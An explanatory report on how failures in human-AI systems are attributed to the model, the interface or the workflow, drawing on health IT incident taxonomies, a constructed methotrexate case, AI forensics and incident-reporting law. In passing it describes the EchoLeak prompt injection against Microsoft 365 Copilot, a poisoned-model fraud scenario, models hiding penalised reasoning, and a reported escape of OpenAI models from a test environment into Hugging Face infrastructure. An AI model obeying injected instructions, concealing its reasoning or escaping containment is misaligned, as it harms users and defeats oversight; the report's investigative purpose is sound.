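# Attributing failures in human-AI systems to the model, the interface, or the workflow

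## What it means to attribute a failure to the model, the interface or the workflow

Failure attribution means finding out which parts of a system contributed to a bad outcome. When people work with an AI assistant, the possible contributors are the AI model, the product built around it, and the people and organisations that use the product. The question arises after any incident, meaning an event that caused harm or could have, including a near miss that somebody stopped in time.

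Most of the data on attributing failures comes from hospitals. Researchers have classified incidents involving health information technology (health IT, such as electronic health records and computerised prescribing) since 2010, long before clinics began to use AI assistants. In their work and in this report, an attribution is a finding about what contributed to a failure, not a finding of blame or legal liability, though people often read it as one.

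### The three parts

The *model* is the trained AI system. An investigator judges it by its output, given the complete input it received. The *interface* is everything the product places between the model and the person: the standing instructions that precede each conversation (the "system prompt"), the data the product retrieves, its connections to other software, the display, and any request for confirmation. The *workflow* is how people and organisations use the product, including who uses it, for what task, and with what permissions, checks, training and time.

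"Interface" here has a wider sense than the everyday one, and much of it is invisible to the user. People who get a bad answer usually blame the model, as many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, did in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. In March the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before answering. Later that month it shipped a bug that affected sessions left idle for an hour. From then on, the bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its choices. In April the company added a standing instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and one evaluation then showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic found no effect on its API, which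 gives developers direct access to the models.

All three changes belong to the interface. Anthropic has an obvious interest in clearing its models, but its account has some outside support. InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found that the assistant did less research before editing code, along with symptoms close to those Anthropic described. Such logs can show that behaviour changed, but identifying which change caused it required the company's own records.

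Other sources divide these categories differently. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), counts training as part of the user interface, while the definitions above put it under workflow. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reviewing clinical AI failures case by case, lists a revised prompt among "model-level changes". An older sociotechnical model of health IT has eight overlapping dimensions and lists people and workflow separately. No fact makes one of these divisions correct, but two investigations that use different ones can agree about everything that happened and still report different causes.

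### Where the borders run

A standing instruction written by the deployer, the firm that puts the model to use, is part of the interface, since the deployer can change it without touching the model. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted extremist replies on the social network X. According to The Decoder, xAI blamed a faulty system prompt and not the underlying language model, saying that an outdated instruction had led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the company's explanation that the instruction came in through a code update, which stayed live for 16 hours. A few days earlier Musk had said the bot was "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a fault in the model. The two diagnoses can both be true. A model that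 produces extremist text because an instruction tells it to match a post's tone has responded badly to its complete input, and an investigator can record that as a second finding. If different firms had trained the model and written the prompt, the attribution would decide who pays, but it mattered little here because xAI had done both.

Failures are harder to attribute in the many assistants that search a store of documents and add the passages they find to the model's input. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for classifying wrong answers from such systems using two scores. Context recall measures whether the retrieved passages contain what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether the passages support the answer given. Low recall means a retrieval failure, whatever the faithfulness. Adequate recall with low faithfulness means a generation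 failure. If both scores are adequate, the fault lies in the reference answer or the judge, and a person reviews the case. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds packing failure, a case between retrieval and generation failure in which the needed evidence is missing from the final text the product assembles for the model.

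Retrieval and packing failures are interface failures. The interface can also contribute to generation failures, because a product setting can make the model's task harder. In the same analysis, as the system retrieved more passages, the right one was more often among them, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number and then declined. On the two scores, such a failure can look like the model's own mistake.

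Neither scheme accounts for false documents. If the search works perfectly and the model faithfully repeats a false document, the error began with whoever wrote it. That makes it a workflow failure, possibly in another organisation. The two scores also don't show whether the product should have marked the document as unverified or whether the model should have noticed something odd.

When an assistant deletes files it should never have been able to reach, the overly broad permission is an interface factor if the vendor shipped the assistant with that access switched on, and a workflow factor if the employer granted it. Often the vendor sets a broad default and the employer never narrows it. The default still matters in that case, even though the employer could have changed it, because users may not change a default even when they are told about it. When Anthropic lowered its reasoning default,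 it added notices at startup and a visible selector, and most users still kept the new setting.

For *Development of a Taxonomy for Medication-Related Patient Safety Events*, two reviewers at the Mayo Clinic sorted help-desk tickets about medication software for children. In 13 of 61 tickets from their calibration round, one reviewer chose "setup incorrect" and the other chose "faulty process/design choices". When a setting is wrong, the reviewer has to decide whether somebody entered it badly or faithfully carried out a bad design. None of those tickets concerned an AI agent's permissions, but permissions raise much the same difficulty. It is probably sensible to record both the default permission and the one granted, along with who could see the setting and who could change it.

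The FDA includes among use-related hazards any aspect of the design that causes a user to fail to perceive, read, understand or act on information, so an overlooked warning is a reason to examine the display before the person. *Medical devices* (2020), a usability standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives deliberate disregard of safety information as an example of "abnormal use", but its definition also requires that the act lie beyond any further reasonable means of controlling the risk through the interface. A clinician who dismisses the fortieth alert of the morning does so deliberately, but this is not abnormal use if the manufacturer could reasonably have shown fewer and better alerts. If the clinic allows two minutes for each patient, that is a workflow factor regardless of the alert's design.

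### Why "use error" replaced "user error"

Safety specialists once spoke of "user error" or "human error" in such cases. William Hyman argued for "use error" in a trade-magazine editorial in 1995, and the term entered the standards for medical devices. Critics objected that the old phrase ended the inquiry too early. An organisation that finds that a user made a mistake tends to retrain or discipline that user and keep the design that led to the mistake. The old phrase survives in public relations, as in Amazon's "user error, not AI" statement.

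Definitions of the new term, "use error", differ. Lowry, Quinn and colleagues (2012), in *Technical Evaluation, Testing, and Validation of the Usability of Electronic Health Records*, reserve it for mistakes caused by a poorly designed interface, such as one with a badly worded message or a missing piece of information. On that definition, calling an event a use error already attributes it to the interface. The FDA definition covers an action, or a failure to act, that the manufacturer did not expect and that led to a result the user did not expect. The result must also have caused harm or been capable of causing it, and device failure must not have been its only cause. This definition leaves the reason for the action open, so it is the better starting point for an investigation. In this report, "use error" means an action in using a product that led to an unintended result, and it does not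 imply that the user was at fault.

### A constructed case

In a hypothetical case, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis moves to a new clinic. She takes 10 mg of methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, once a week, but her previous clinic's record mistakenly lists the dose as daily. The new clinic's AI assistant reads the record and drafts a refill for 10 mg daily. The screen shows the draft without its source, and the clinician, who is running late, signs it. No pharmacist checks refills. The patient takes the tablets every day and ends up in hospital.

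The Sentinel Initiative's *FDA Labeling Change* notes that methotrexate taken daily by mistake can be fatal, and that nobody knows how often the mistake occurs. The US National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) describes a patient whose wrong-frequency error was discovered only three weeks later, when the patient asked for a refill and spoke to a pharmacist. A long hospital stay followed.

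Mui and colleagues tested a case very similar to the constructed one. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a vignette in which the outside records listed methotrexate 10 mg with no frequency, and the patient asked for a daily refill "as printed on her pill bottle". The model recommended the daily refill, with routine monitoring.

That result is the best evidence for blaming the model. Daily methotrexate for arthritis is a well-known hazard, and a competent assistant should query it. In the vignette, the standing instructions told the model to name any missing information its recommendation depended on, and the frequency was missing from the records. The model is less clearly at fault in the constructed case, where the record states a frequency. A vendor could reply that the assistant's job was to copy the record accurately, and that a drafting tool that overrides medical records on its own judgement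 would create other dangers.

The argument for blaming the interface is that the clinician saw a finished draft with no sign that its most dangerous word, "daily", came from an unverified outside record. The product also let a daily order through without any check. Such a check would not be unusual, since NABP relays a recommendation that electronic systems default to a weekly schedule for oral methotrexate and require a cancer-related reason for a daily one. However, the clinician could have opened the chart and did not, which weakens the case against the interface.

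The argument for blaming the workflow is that a draft is not final until a clinician signs it, and clinicians do catch errors when they review drafts. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review of speech-recognition notes, though these figures may not carry over to prescriptions. The clinic weakened this check by overloading the clinician, and it had no second check. The same paper reports that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is absent, and this screen did not show the source.

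People who agree on every fact in the case can still disagree about which part failed, because they must compare what each part did with what it should have done, and the sequence of events does not establish what it should have done. The model did its job if the vendor sold the assistant as a transcription aid, but not if the vendor sold it as decision support. But-for reasoning, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a given factor, does not single out one part either, because a change to the draft, the screen or the checks could have stopped the error.

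### Explanation, responsibility and repair

Attributing a failure is difficult partly because the word "cause" covers three questions. The first is what explains the outcome, and the answer is the whole chain of events, from the mistaken record to the missing pharmacist. The second is who is accountable, which depends on duties, contracts and professional rules as well as on the events. The clinician signed the prescription and may be accountable for the error even if a better screen would have prevented it. The third is what to change, and the best change may not be to the part that went most wrong.

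Mui and colleagues show that a failure attributed to the model can be addressed without changing the model. Their two reviewers put the mechanism of the methotrexate vignette largely in the model, which followed an erroneous source and failed to detect the hazard. The corrective actions they list all leave the model unchanged: a fixed software check on methotrexate frequency, a step to verify the medication list, a warning when outside documentation is incomplete, pharmacist review of high-risk refills, and monitoring for similar events. This is reasonable because a clinic cannot retrain a model it licenses, and a simple rule that blocks daily methotrexate works whichever model wrote the draft.

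They also reject the "false choice" between blaming the AI system and blaming the clinician, and want reviews to be "blame-free but not accountability-free". They propose that each review end with a corrective action, a named owner and a timeline, though no institution has yet tested the proposal prospectively. Someone could then be responsible for a repair without being at fault for the event, and people might have less reason to hide what they did.

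The label still matters because organisations use it to decide who should fix the problem. A finding against the model goes to the developer, who may retrain it, or to the buyer, who may choose another. The vendor can show the source beside the draft and add the frequency check. Only the new clinic can give its clinicians more time or have a pharmacist look at refills, and only the previous clinic can correct its record. If the new clinic files the event as a careless signature, it will probably remind its staff to read more carefully, and the screen will still show drafts without their sources.

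## The record an investigator needs

The methotrexate case was easy to argue about because all the facts were given. A real investigation would start with a patient in hospital and a signed prescription for daily tablets, and several explanations would fit. The assistant may have invented the word "daily" or copied it from the old clinic's record, or the clinician may have typed it over a correct draft. The investigator can rule out an explanation only if a record contradicts it, and many of the relevant records are lost within weeks unless someone has arranged to keep them.

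### What has to survive

| Record | Rival explanations it helps to separate | In the methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Complete input to the model, including hidden standing instructions | The model mishandled good information, or never received it | Did "daily" reach the model, and did the instructions tell it to query doubtful doses? |
| The model's raw output | The model made the error, or the product or user introduced it later | Did the draft already contain "daily"? |
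| Model and product versions, with a log of changes | An old weakness, or a recent update | Had the vendor changed the model or the prompt that month? |
| Settings, such as the degree of randomness | The model's usual behaviour, or the effect of a product setting | Had the vendor lowered the reasoning level to save time? |
| Retrieved documents, as they stood at the time | The search missed the right document, or the document was wrong | Did the old record list a daily dose then, or did somebody edit it later? |
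| Tool calls and their results | The model never asked for a check, or the check failed | Did the assistant request a dose check that timed out? |
| The screen as the user saw it | The user overlooked a warning, or no warning appeared | Did the draft show where "daily" came from? |
| The user's actions, with times | The user skipped the check, or checked and was still misled | Did the clinician open the chart, and how long before signing? |
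| Permissions, staffing, training and second checks | One person's lapse, or conditions that made lapses likely | How many refills did the clinician sign that morning? |

An investigator needs the complete input as the model received it. The product assembles that text for each request from the standing instructions, the retrieved passages, the earlier conversation and whatever the user typed. A saved copy of the patient's chart is no substitute, because the product may have shortened the chart to fit. The investigator also needs the raw output, because the interface may not show all of it. If the model wrote "daily (please verify)" and the order form had room only for a dose and a frequency, the model's answer will look worse on the screen than it was.

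Investigators can use records like these to rule out an explanation more easily than to establish one. If "daily" appears in the input, the model did not invent it, but investigators cannot tell from the log whether a competent assistant should have questioned it.

Gaps in the record can also bias the finding. Medical record software normally logs who signed an order and when, so the evidence against the clinician will probably survive, but the input assembled for the model and what the screen showed may be lost. An investigator who relies only on the surviving evidence could easily conclude that the clinician's carelessness was the only cause.

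### Records for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators need when the AI system is an agent, one that carries out tasks by acting on other software. It draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which traces a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to an individual's mistake.

Their chain has three kinds of factor. *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next: the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to a particular use, and include a vague request, a tool with excessive access or a web page with false content. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term does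 not imply a human-like mind. In the methotrexate case, the old clinic's record would be a contextual factor, the missing dose check a system factor, and the failure to recognise a dangerous dose an error of understanding.

These categories don't match the division into model, interface and workflow. Training belongs to the model and the system prompt to the interface, yet both count as system factors, so readers cannot tell from a finding of "system factor" whether the developer or the vendor should act. Ezell and colleagues also concede that the line between system and context can blur. An agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, is part of the system, but it encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise analysts to use whichever category best helps to find a remedy, or both. This advice is sensible for repairs but less useful for counting incidents,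 since two analysts could both follow it and file the same fact differently.

The more useful part of the framework matches each record to the factors it can reveal. System prompts, scaffolding logs and change logs can reveal system factors, while user prompts, outside information and tool details can reveal contextual ones. Evidence of cognitive errors comes from the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, log details such as timestamps, and the settings and system access an investigator needs to reconstruct the incident.

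Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what happens without these records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information showed that the scaffolding had neither filtered the email nor blocked the disclosure, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the system ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences.

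Their list covers the results the software returned to the user, but not how the screen presented them or what the user did next. Those gaps may be tolerable for an agent that works alone. But when a clinician signs an assistant's drafts, the missing records contain much of the evidence about the interface and the workflow, so the table above adds them.

### How long the logs last

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report identify the exact model and system version, the tools involved and any settings that are not sensitive, and include logs, redacted where privacy requires. They recommend that firms keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the state of each tool before and after use, and a log of changes for each new version, in case an investigator asks for them.

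Firms often delete such material quickly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If an error took three weeks to surface, as the one NABP described did, a 30-day default would leave about nine days to suspect the assistant and request the log. A hospital that had chosen zero retention to protect its patients would have no log to request from the developer, though the vendor or the hospital might have its own copy.

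Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that firms can extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer storage where the stakes are higher, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. An extension helps only if the firm learns of the incident before it deletes the data, and automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also warn that longer storage increases the privacy risk, because attackers can sometimes identify individuals in pseudonymised data.

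### Who can see what

Even when all the records survive, no single party is likely to hold them. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) therefore group investigations by what the investigator can access. An investigator with *white-box* access, usually the developer, has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the training data and the training process. *Grey-box* access, which they consider the most common, covers the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool records, but not the inside of the model. A firm that deploys somebody else's model typically has this access. With *black-box* access, an investigator sees only inputs and outputs, as an outside regulator often does.

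They illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial firm's assistant, built on another company's model, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can show that a suspect document in its store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that its transaction checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator builds a stand-in model from the assistant's observed behaviour and shows that the harm is systematic, but cannot tell whether the model or the input caused it.

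The authors chose the outcome of this example, and they call their procedure "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". They also caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. "High confidence" is therefore relative, and the party that holds it may have the most to lose from the finding.

An output depends on both the model and its complete input, but an outsider such as the regulator usually sees only what the user typed. A model trained on poisoned examples might recommend the fraudulent product whatever the input contained, while a sound model might recommend it because a hidden passage in the input praised it. The regulator sees the same recommendation in both cases, and asking the assistant more questions may not help, since the application can add the same hidden passage each time.

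To tell whether the model or its input caused a failure, somebody has to give the suspect input to a different model or a clean input to the same one. An outsider can sometimes test the same model with a clean input if the developer sells direct access to it. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it found that its Claude Code problems did not affect direct access. The test does not work for a model that a firm has adapted privately or that the developer has since changed.

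In the methotrexate case, no single party could complete the table. The clinic would hold the chart, the signing log and the staff rota. The vendor would probably hold the standing instructions, the assembled input and the display code, and the developer would hold the model.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank the evidence by how quickly it vanishes, adapting a list that investigators use for ordinary computers. The working memory of the AI chips disappears first, sometimes within a single request. The assembled input usually disappears with the request unless somebody logs it. Server logs last longer, if somebody switched them on, and the document store lasts but keeps changing. The weights and training data are the most stable evidence and often reveal the most about causes, but the people who first notice the harm can rarely get access to them. The practical rule is to start with whatever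 accessible evidence will vanish soonest, even if longer-lasting evidence would prove more.

### Evidence that changes

An investigator who has the complete input may still be unable to reproduce the failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other sources of variation, including altered document stores, changes in a tool's state, and hidden routing of requests to different models.

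One clean rerun proves little. If an assistant makes a certain mistake in one run out of 20, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten independent reruns will show it. A rerun that repeats the error shows that the model can fail in this way, but not how often. Saved settings reduce the uncertainty but may not remove it, and replaying an incident is a test with its own design problems.

Developers can also update a model without notice, or retire it, between the incident and the investigation. A version number is of limited help, because the product around the model changes too, as Claude Code did three times in two months. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an observed behaviour to the model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions behind it. The EU's AI Act does not yet define such a mechanism.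 Without one, an outsider who tests today's model has to assume it is the same one that was running when the harm occurred.

Many models produce a chain of thought before they answer, which may help with some of these problems because it sometimes plainly states a false assumption or a plan to cheat. But Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and other work in which penalising models for undesirable reasoning led them to hide the behaviour. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

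The text is still worth keeping as a source of leads. If the assistant wrote that methotrexate is normally taken weekly and then drafted a daily dose, the investigator knows that the relevant fact came up. The fact may also have played a part even if the assistant wrote nothing about frequency.

### What the law requires

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duty to report. Providers of high-risk AI systems must tell national authorities about any "serious incident", but not about near misses. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, the term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report the infrastructure cases, ten to report a death and 15 to report the rest.

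Other articles of the Act should supply the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to requirements that high-risk systems automatically record events in enough detail for someone to reconstruct how they functioned, and that firms keep the logs. These requirements do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "AI Omnibus", postponed them, along with the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

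Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. So the duty to report seems to have begun well before the duty to keep the logs a report would rely on, and before the rules that define the systems it covers. It is unclear what the duty to report can require of anyone in the meantime. The final guidance is also late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission issued a draft in September 2025 and had still not published the final version in the summer of 2026.

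The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office order firms to give access to their AI systems, explain them, and retain data. This power would help with outside access, but it mainly covers systems built by the same company or group that made the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms. It would normally not cover a clinical assistant that one firm built on another firm's model, even though the two firms have the most reason to blame each other in that arrangement.

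A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories promise to report the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Commenting on an earlier draft, Ezell and colleagues complained that the EU had not described how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information it should use.

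Regulators have begun to receive such reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

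US state laws on frontier models are narrower. Sidhu and colleagues report that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

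Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, adopts the same definition. The methotrexate case fits none of the four. In the EU, the patient's hospital stay could count as serious harm to health, but only if the law classed the assistant as high-risk.

Even a compulsory report may contain little about causes. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on whether incident reports should support causal analysis or merely flag events for someone else to investigate, and the forms differ accordingly. On the OECD's form, the reporter states whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose from categories such as overreliance and human error. On the Commission's form, the reporter answers "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and gives the definitive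 answer in the final report. Open questions like these can produce reports with too little detail to classify. For example, a clinic could complete the form by writing that the clinician signed without checking.

Sidhu and colleagues propose that forms list the places to look, including the data, the model, the system, the context of use and governance. They also propose that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. On such a form, a clinic that had never seen the assistant's full input would have to mark the model's part in the error as unknown.

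## How health IT schemes sort incidents

When a hospital receives an incident report, someone has to decide what kind of problem it describes. That decision determines how the incident is counted and often which department or company hears about it. Two schemes recur in health IT research. Farah Magrabi and colleagues built a list of problem types from incident reports in Australia. Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh built a model of the factors that affect how safely hospital software works, from hardware to government rules.

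### A list built from incident reports

*An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents* (Magrabi, Ong and colleagues, 2010) searched 42,616 incidents from 2003 to 2005 in a voluntary reporting database covering one Australian state. It found 123 incidents involving computers, and 99 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unrelated reports. Some reports described more than one problem, so the 99 incidents contained 117 problems.

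The researchers first read a quarter of the reports and looked for "natural categories", groupings that emerged from the reports. Two coders then independently placed each remaining incident in one or more categories. The finished list had 32 types of problem. Its main groups match the stages of handling information on a computer: input (31% of problems), transfer (20%) and output (20%). General technical problems made up another 24%.

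They also divided the problems into two broader classes, machine related (55%) and human-computer interaction (45%). Machine problems mostly delayed clinical tasks (70%), while interaction problems mostly forced someone to redo work (78%). With only 117 problems the evidence is thin, but this difference in consequences suggests that the coders had separated two distinct kinds of problem.

Computer-related incidents made up only 0.2% of all reports, but this is a poor guide to how often computers contribute to harm. A nurse who misreads a badly laid-out screen and gives the wrong dose may report the dosing error without mentioning the screen. A list built from such reports covers the problems that staff notice and think worth reporting.

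Magrabi's group later added categories of software problem to the classification after studying 30 months of reports to the FDA, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *A health IT-related classification system* (2019). The group then validated the list on 850 incidents that the National Health Service in England had recorded over six years, and on 90 that Australian general practitioners had reported. In 2019 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it as the basis for ISO/TS 20405, a technical specification for reporting on the safety of health software. Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues (2021) still found no international consensus on a standard format, as they wrote in *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents*, and developed their own classification in Finland.

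The American reports differed greatly from the Australian ones. Magrabi, Ong and Coiera (2016), in *Health IT for Patient Safety and Improving the Safety of Health IT*, state that 96% of the problems reported to the FDA involved technical failure. American software is unlikely to have been so much worse. The FDA's database, MAUDE, collects reports about medical devices, and people who write to a device regulator have usually already decided that a device was at fault. So the balance between machine and human problems in any collection of reports depends partly on who sent them and to whom.

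### The Australian Commission's version

The Australian Commission, a government agency, publishes a version of the list for hospitals introducing electronic medication systems. This version has 24 categories under four headings.

| Heading | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability and infrastructure | Nine, including slow networks, power failures and viruses | No workstation is free |
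| Using the system | Permissions, training, wrong entry or retrieval, cognitive load, unauthorised access | A doctor prescribes the wrong medication |
| Problems with the system | Wrong output, usability, fit with workflow, local configuration, links to devices, links to other systems | A drop-down list has its options in a counterintuitive order |
| Transitions and need for vigilance | Mixed paper and electronic records, record migration, software updates, downtime procedures | Old prescriptions appear in the current medicines list |

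Poor usability and poor fit with workflow appear under problems with the system, while wrong entry appears under use. Many incidents involve both. Magrabi and colleagues describe a prescribing system in which users had to scroll through a menu with too many options in a confusing order, and a patient received an excessive dose as a result. Under the Australian list, the menu is a problem with the system and the doctor's selection is a use error. A coder who may choose only one category has to leave out the other problem. A coder who reads only "doctor selected wrong dose" can't record the menu problem, because the description doesn't include it.

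The same authors write that poor interfaces cause use errors by increasing the mental load on clinicians. The usability category then describes a cause and the wrong-entry category its effect, but the two count toward different totals. If a vendor released a more confusing screen, a hospital that counted incidents by heading could see its "use" problems rise and conclude that its staff needed more training.

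The line between a wrong entry and a mismatch between a system and its users can be fine. Magrabi and colleagues give the example of a record system that displayed weights in pounds to clinicians who worked in kilograms, which is a mismatch. If a nurse instead types a weight in pounds into a field meant for kilograms, the natural category is wrong entry. But if the field had no label showing the unit, the two cases are much alike.

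The headings also don't show who should fix a problem. The Commission's examples of use problems include a privacy setting that hid test results from every clinician except the one who had ordered them. Its examples of system problems include a set of drug alerts that nobody had configured correctly for the hospital. Hospital staff may have chosen both settings, so a manager who sent every system problem to the vendor would misdirect some of them.

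### Eight dimensions instead of one list

Sittig and Singh began with a model of how health IT works in practice. Their chapter *A New Socio-technical Model for Studying Health Information Technology*, based on a 2010 paper, describes the model's eight dimensions. The model is "sociotechnical" because it treats the technology and the people around it as one system.

- *Hardware and software* run the clinical applications.
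- *Clinical content* is the data, text and images in those applications.
- The *human-computer interface* is whatever users can see, touch or hear.
- *People* includes developers and patients as well as clinicians.
- *Workflow and communication* are the steps that get care to the patient.
- *Internal organisational features* include policies, procedures and culture.
- *External rules and regulations* come from outside the organisation.
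- *Measurement and monitoring* means checking what effects the technology has, including unintended ones.

Sittig and Singh describe the dimensions as "not independent, sequential, or hierarchical". An investigator can therefore assign several to one incident without naming a main cause.

Singh and Sittig also worked with Meeks, Smith and colleagues to apply the model to 100 completed investigations from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system. *An analysis of electronic health record-related patient safety concerns* (2014) found that 70 of them involved two or more of the model's dimensions. In one incident, a pharmacist approving an unusually large order for a diuretic entered the wrong dose. The software displayed a warning, but the pharmacist overrode it because it was known for false alarms. A nurse unaware of the discrepancy then gave the patient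 too much. The researchers found that hardware and software, the interface, people, and workflow and communication all contributed.

If the coders had had to choose between the pharmacist and the warning, they would have left out half of what happened. But even the four labels don't show that the false alarms came first and gave the pharmacist a reason to distrust the warning.

Meeks and colleagues also assigned each incident to one broad category, classing 74 as unsafe technology, 25 as unsafe use and one as a failure to monitor safety. Some of these choices must have been difficult. In 36 incidents the display had failed to give users the information they needed, and the researchers classed 22 of these as unsafe technology and 13 as unsafe use. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not report how many there were.

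### What the Joint Commission found

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, collects reports of "sentinel events". When Castro, Buczkowski and colleagues analysed these reports, the Commission defined such events as unexpected deaths, serious injuries, or the risk of either. Their paper, *Investigations of Health IT–related Deaths, Serious Injuries or Unsafe Conditions* (2015), covers 3,375 events that hospitals reported between January 2010 and June 2013. Database and keyword searches produced 195 candidates. Two nurses and the lead investigator then read the full reports, including the hospitals' own analyses of causes, and judged that health IT had contributed to 120 of the events. These affected 125 patients, of whom 66 died.

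The team found 305 contributing factors and sorted them with a scheme that grouped categories from Magrabi's list and other sources under Sittig and Singh's eight dimensions. The table compares the results with those of the VA study. The VA percentages are shares of the 207 dimensions that Meeks and colleagues assigned to their 100 incidents.

| Dimension | Joint Commission (305 factors) | VA (207 assignments) |
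|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interface | 33% | 14% |
| Workflow and communication | 24% | 17% |
| Clinical content | 23% | 18% |
| Internal policies, procedures and culture | 7% | 3% |
| People | 6% | 10% |
| Hardware and software | 6% | 37% |
| External rules and regulations | 1% | 1% |
| Measurement and monitoring | 1% | under 1% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because one Joint Commission event could add several factors to the same dimension, but this probably doesn't explain so large a gap for hardware and software. VA staff usually reported a concern to their local IT department, which passed it to a national helpdesk, so technical faults could easily enter the data. The Joint Commission's reports came from hospitals that had investigated a death or a serious injury. The coders may also have applied the categories differently. Meeks and colleagues marked hardware and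 software as a factor in 22 of their 36 display problems, and other coders might have marked only the interface in some of these.

Under the definitions given at the start, the interface seems to account for more of the factors in the Joint Commission's figures than the workflow does, but that ranking might change under another scheme. The human-computer interface and clinical content together account for 56% of the factors, while workflow, people and internal policies account for 36%. Clinical content is grouped with the interface here because much of it consisted of missing safeguards, such as an alarm for excessive doses that clinicians had expected the software to provide. Castro and colleagues also counted data-entry mistakes, such as typing a dose into the wrong field, under the human-computer interface, whereas the Australian list would put them under use. The dimension totals don't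 show how many of the 101 interface factors were mistakes of this kind.

The figures are also easy to misread. The Joint Commission's *Safe use of health information technology* (2015), a safety alert for hospitals, gives the same distribution next to the number of events, so a reader could conclude that the interface contributed to a third of those events. The true proportion could be as high as 84%, if each of the 101 interface factors came from a different event.

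In his doctoral thesis, *Classification of Health Information Technology-Related Contributing Factors to Patient Safety Events* (2014), the lead investigator, Castro, tested the composite scheme on the same 120 events. He found 50 of the 77 possible types of factor and none that fell outside the eight dimensions, which he took as a sign that the scheme is sufficient. This is rather weak evidence, because it's hard to imagine a factor that would fall outside all eight when one dimension covers everyone who deals with the technology and another covers everything about the organisation.

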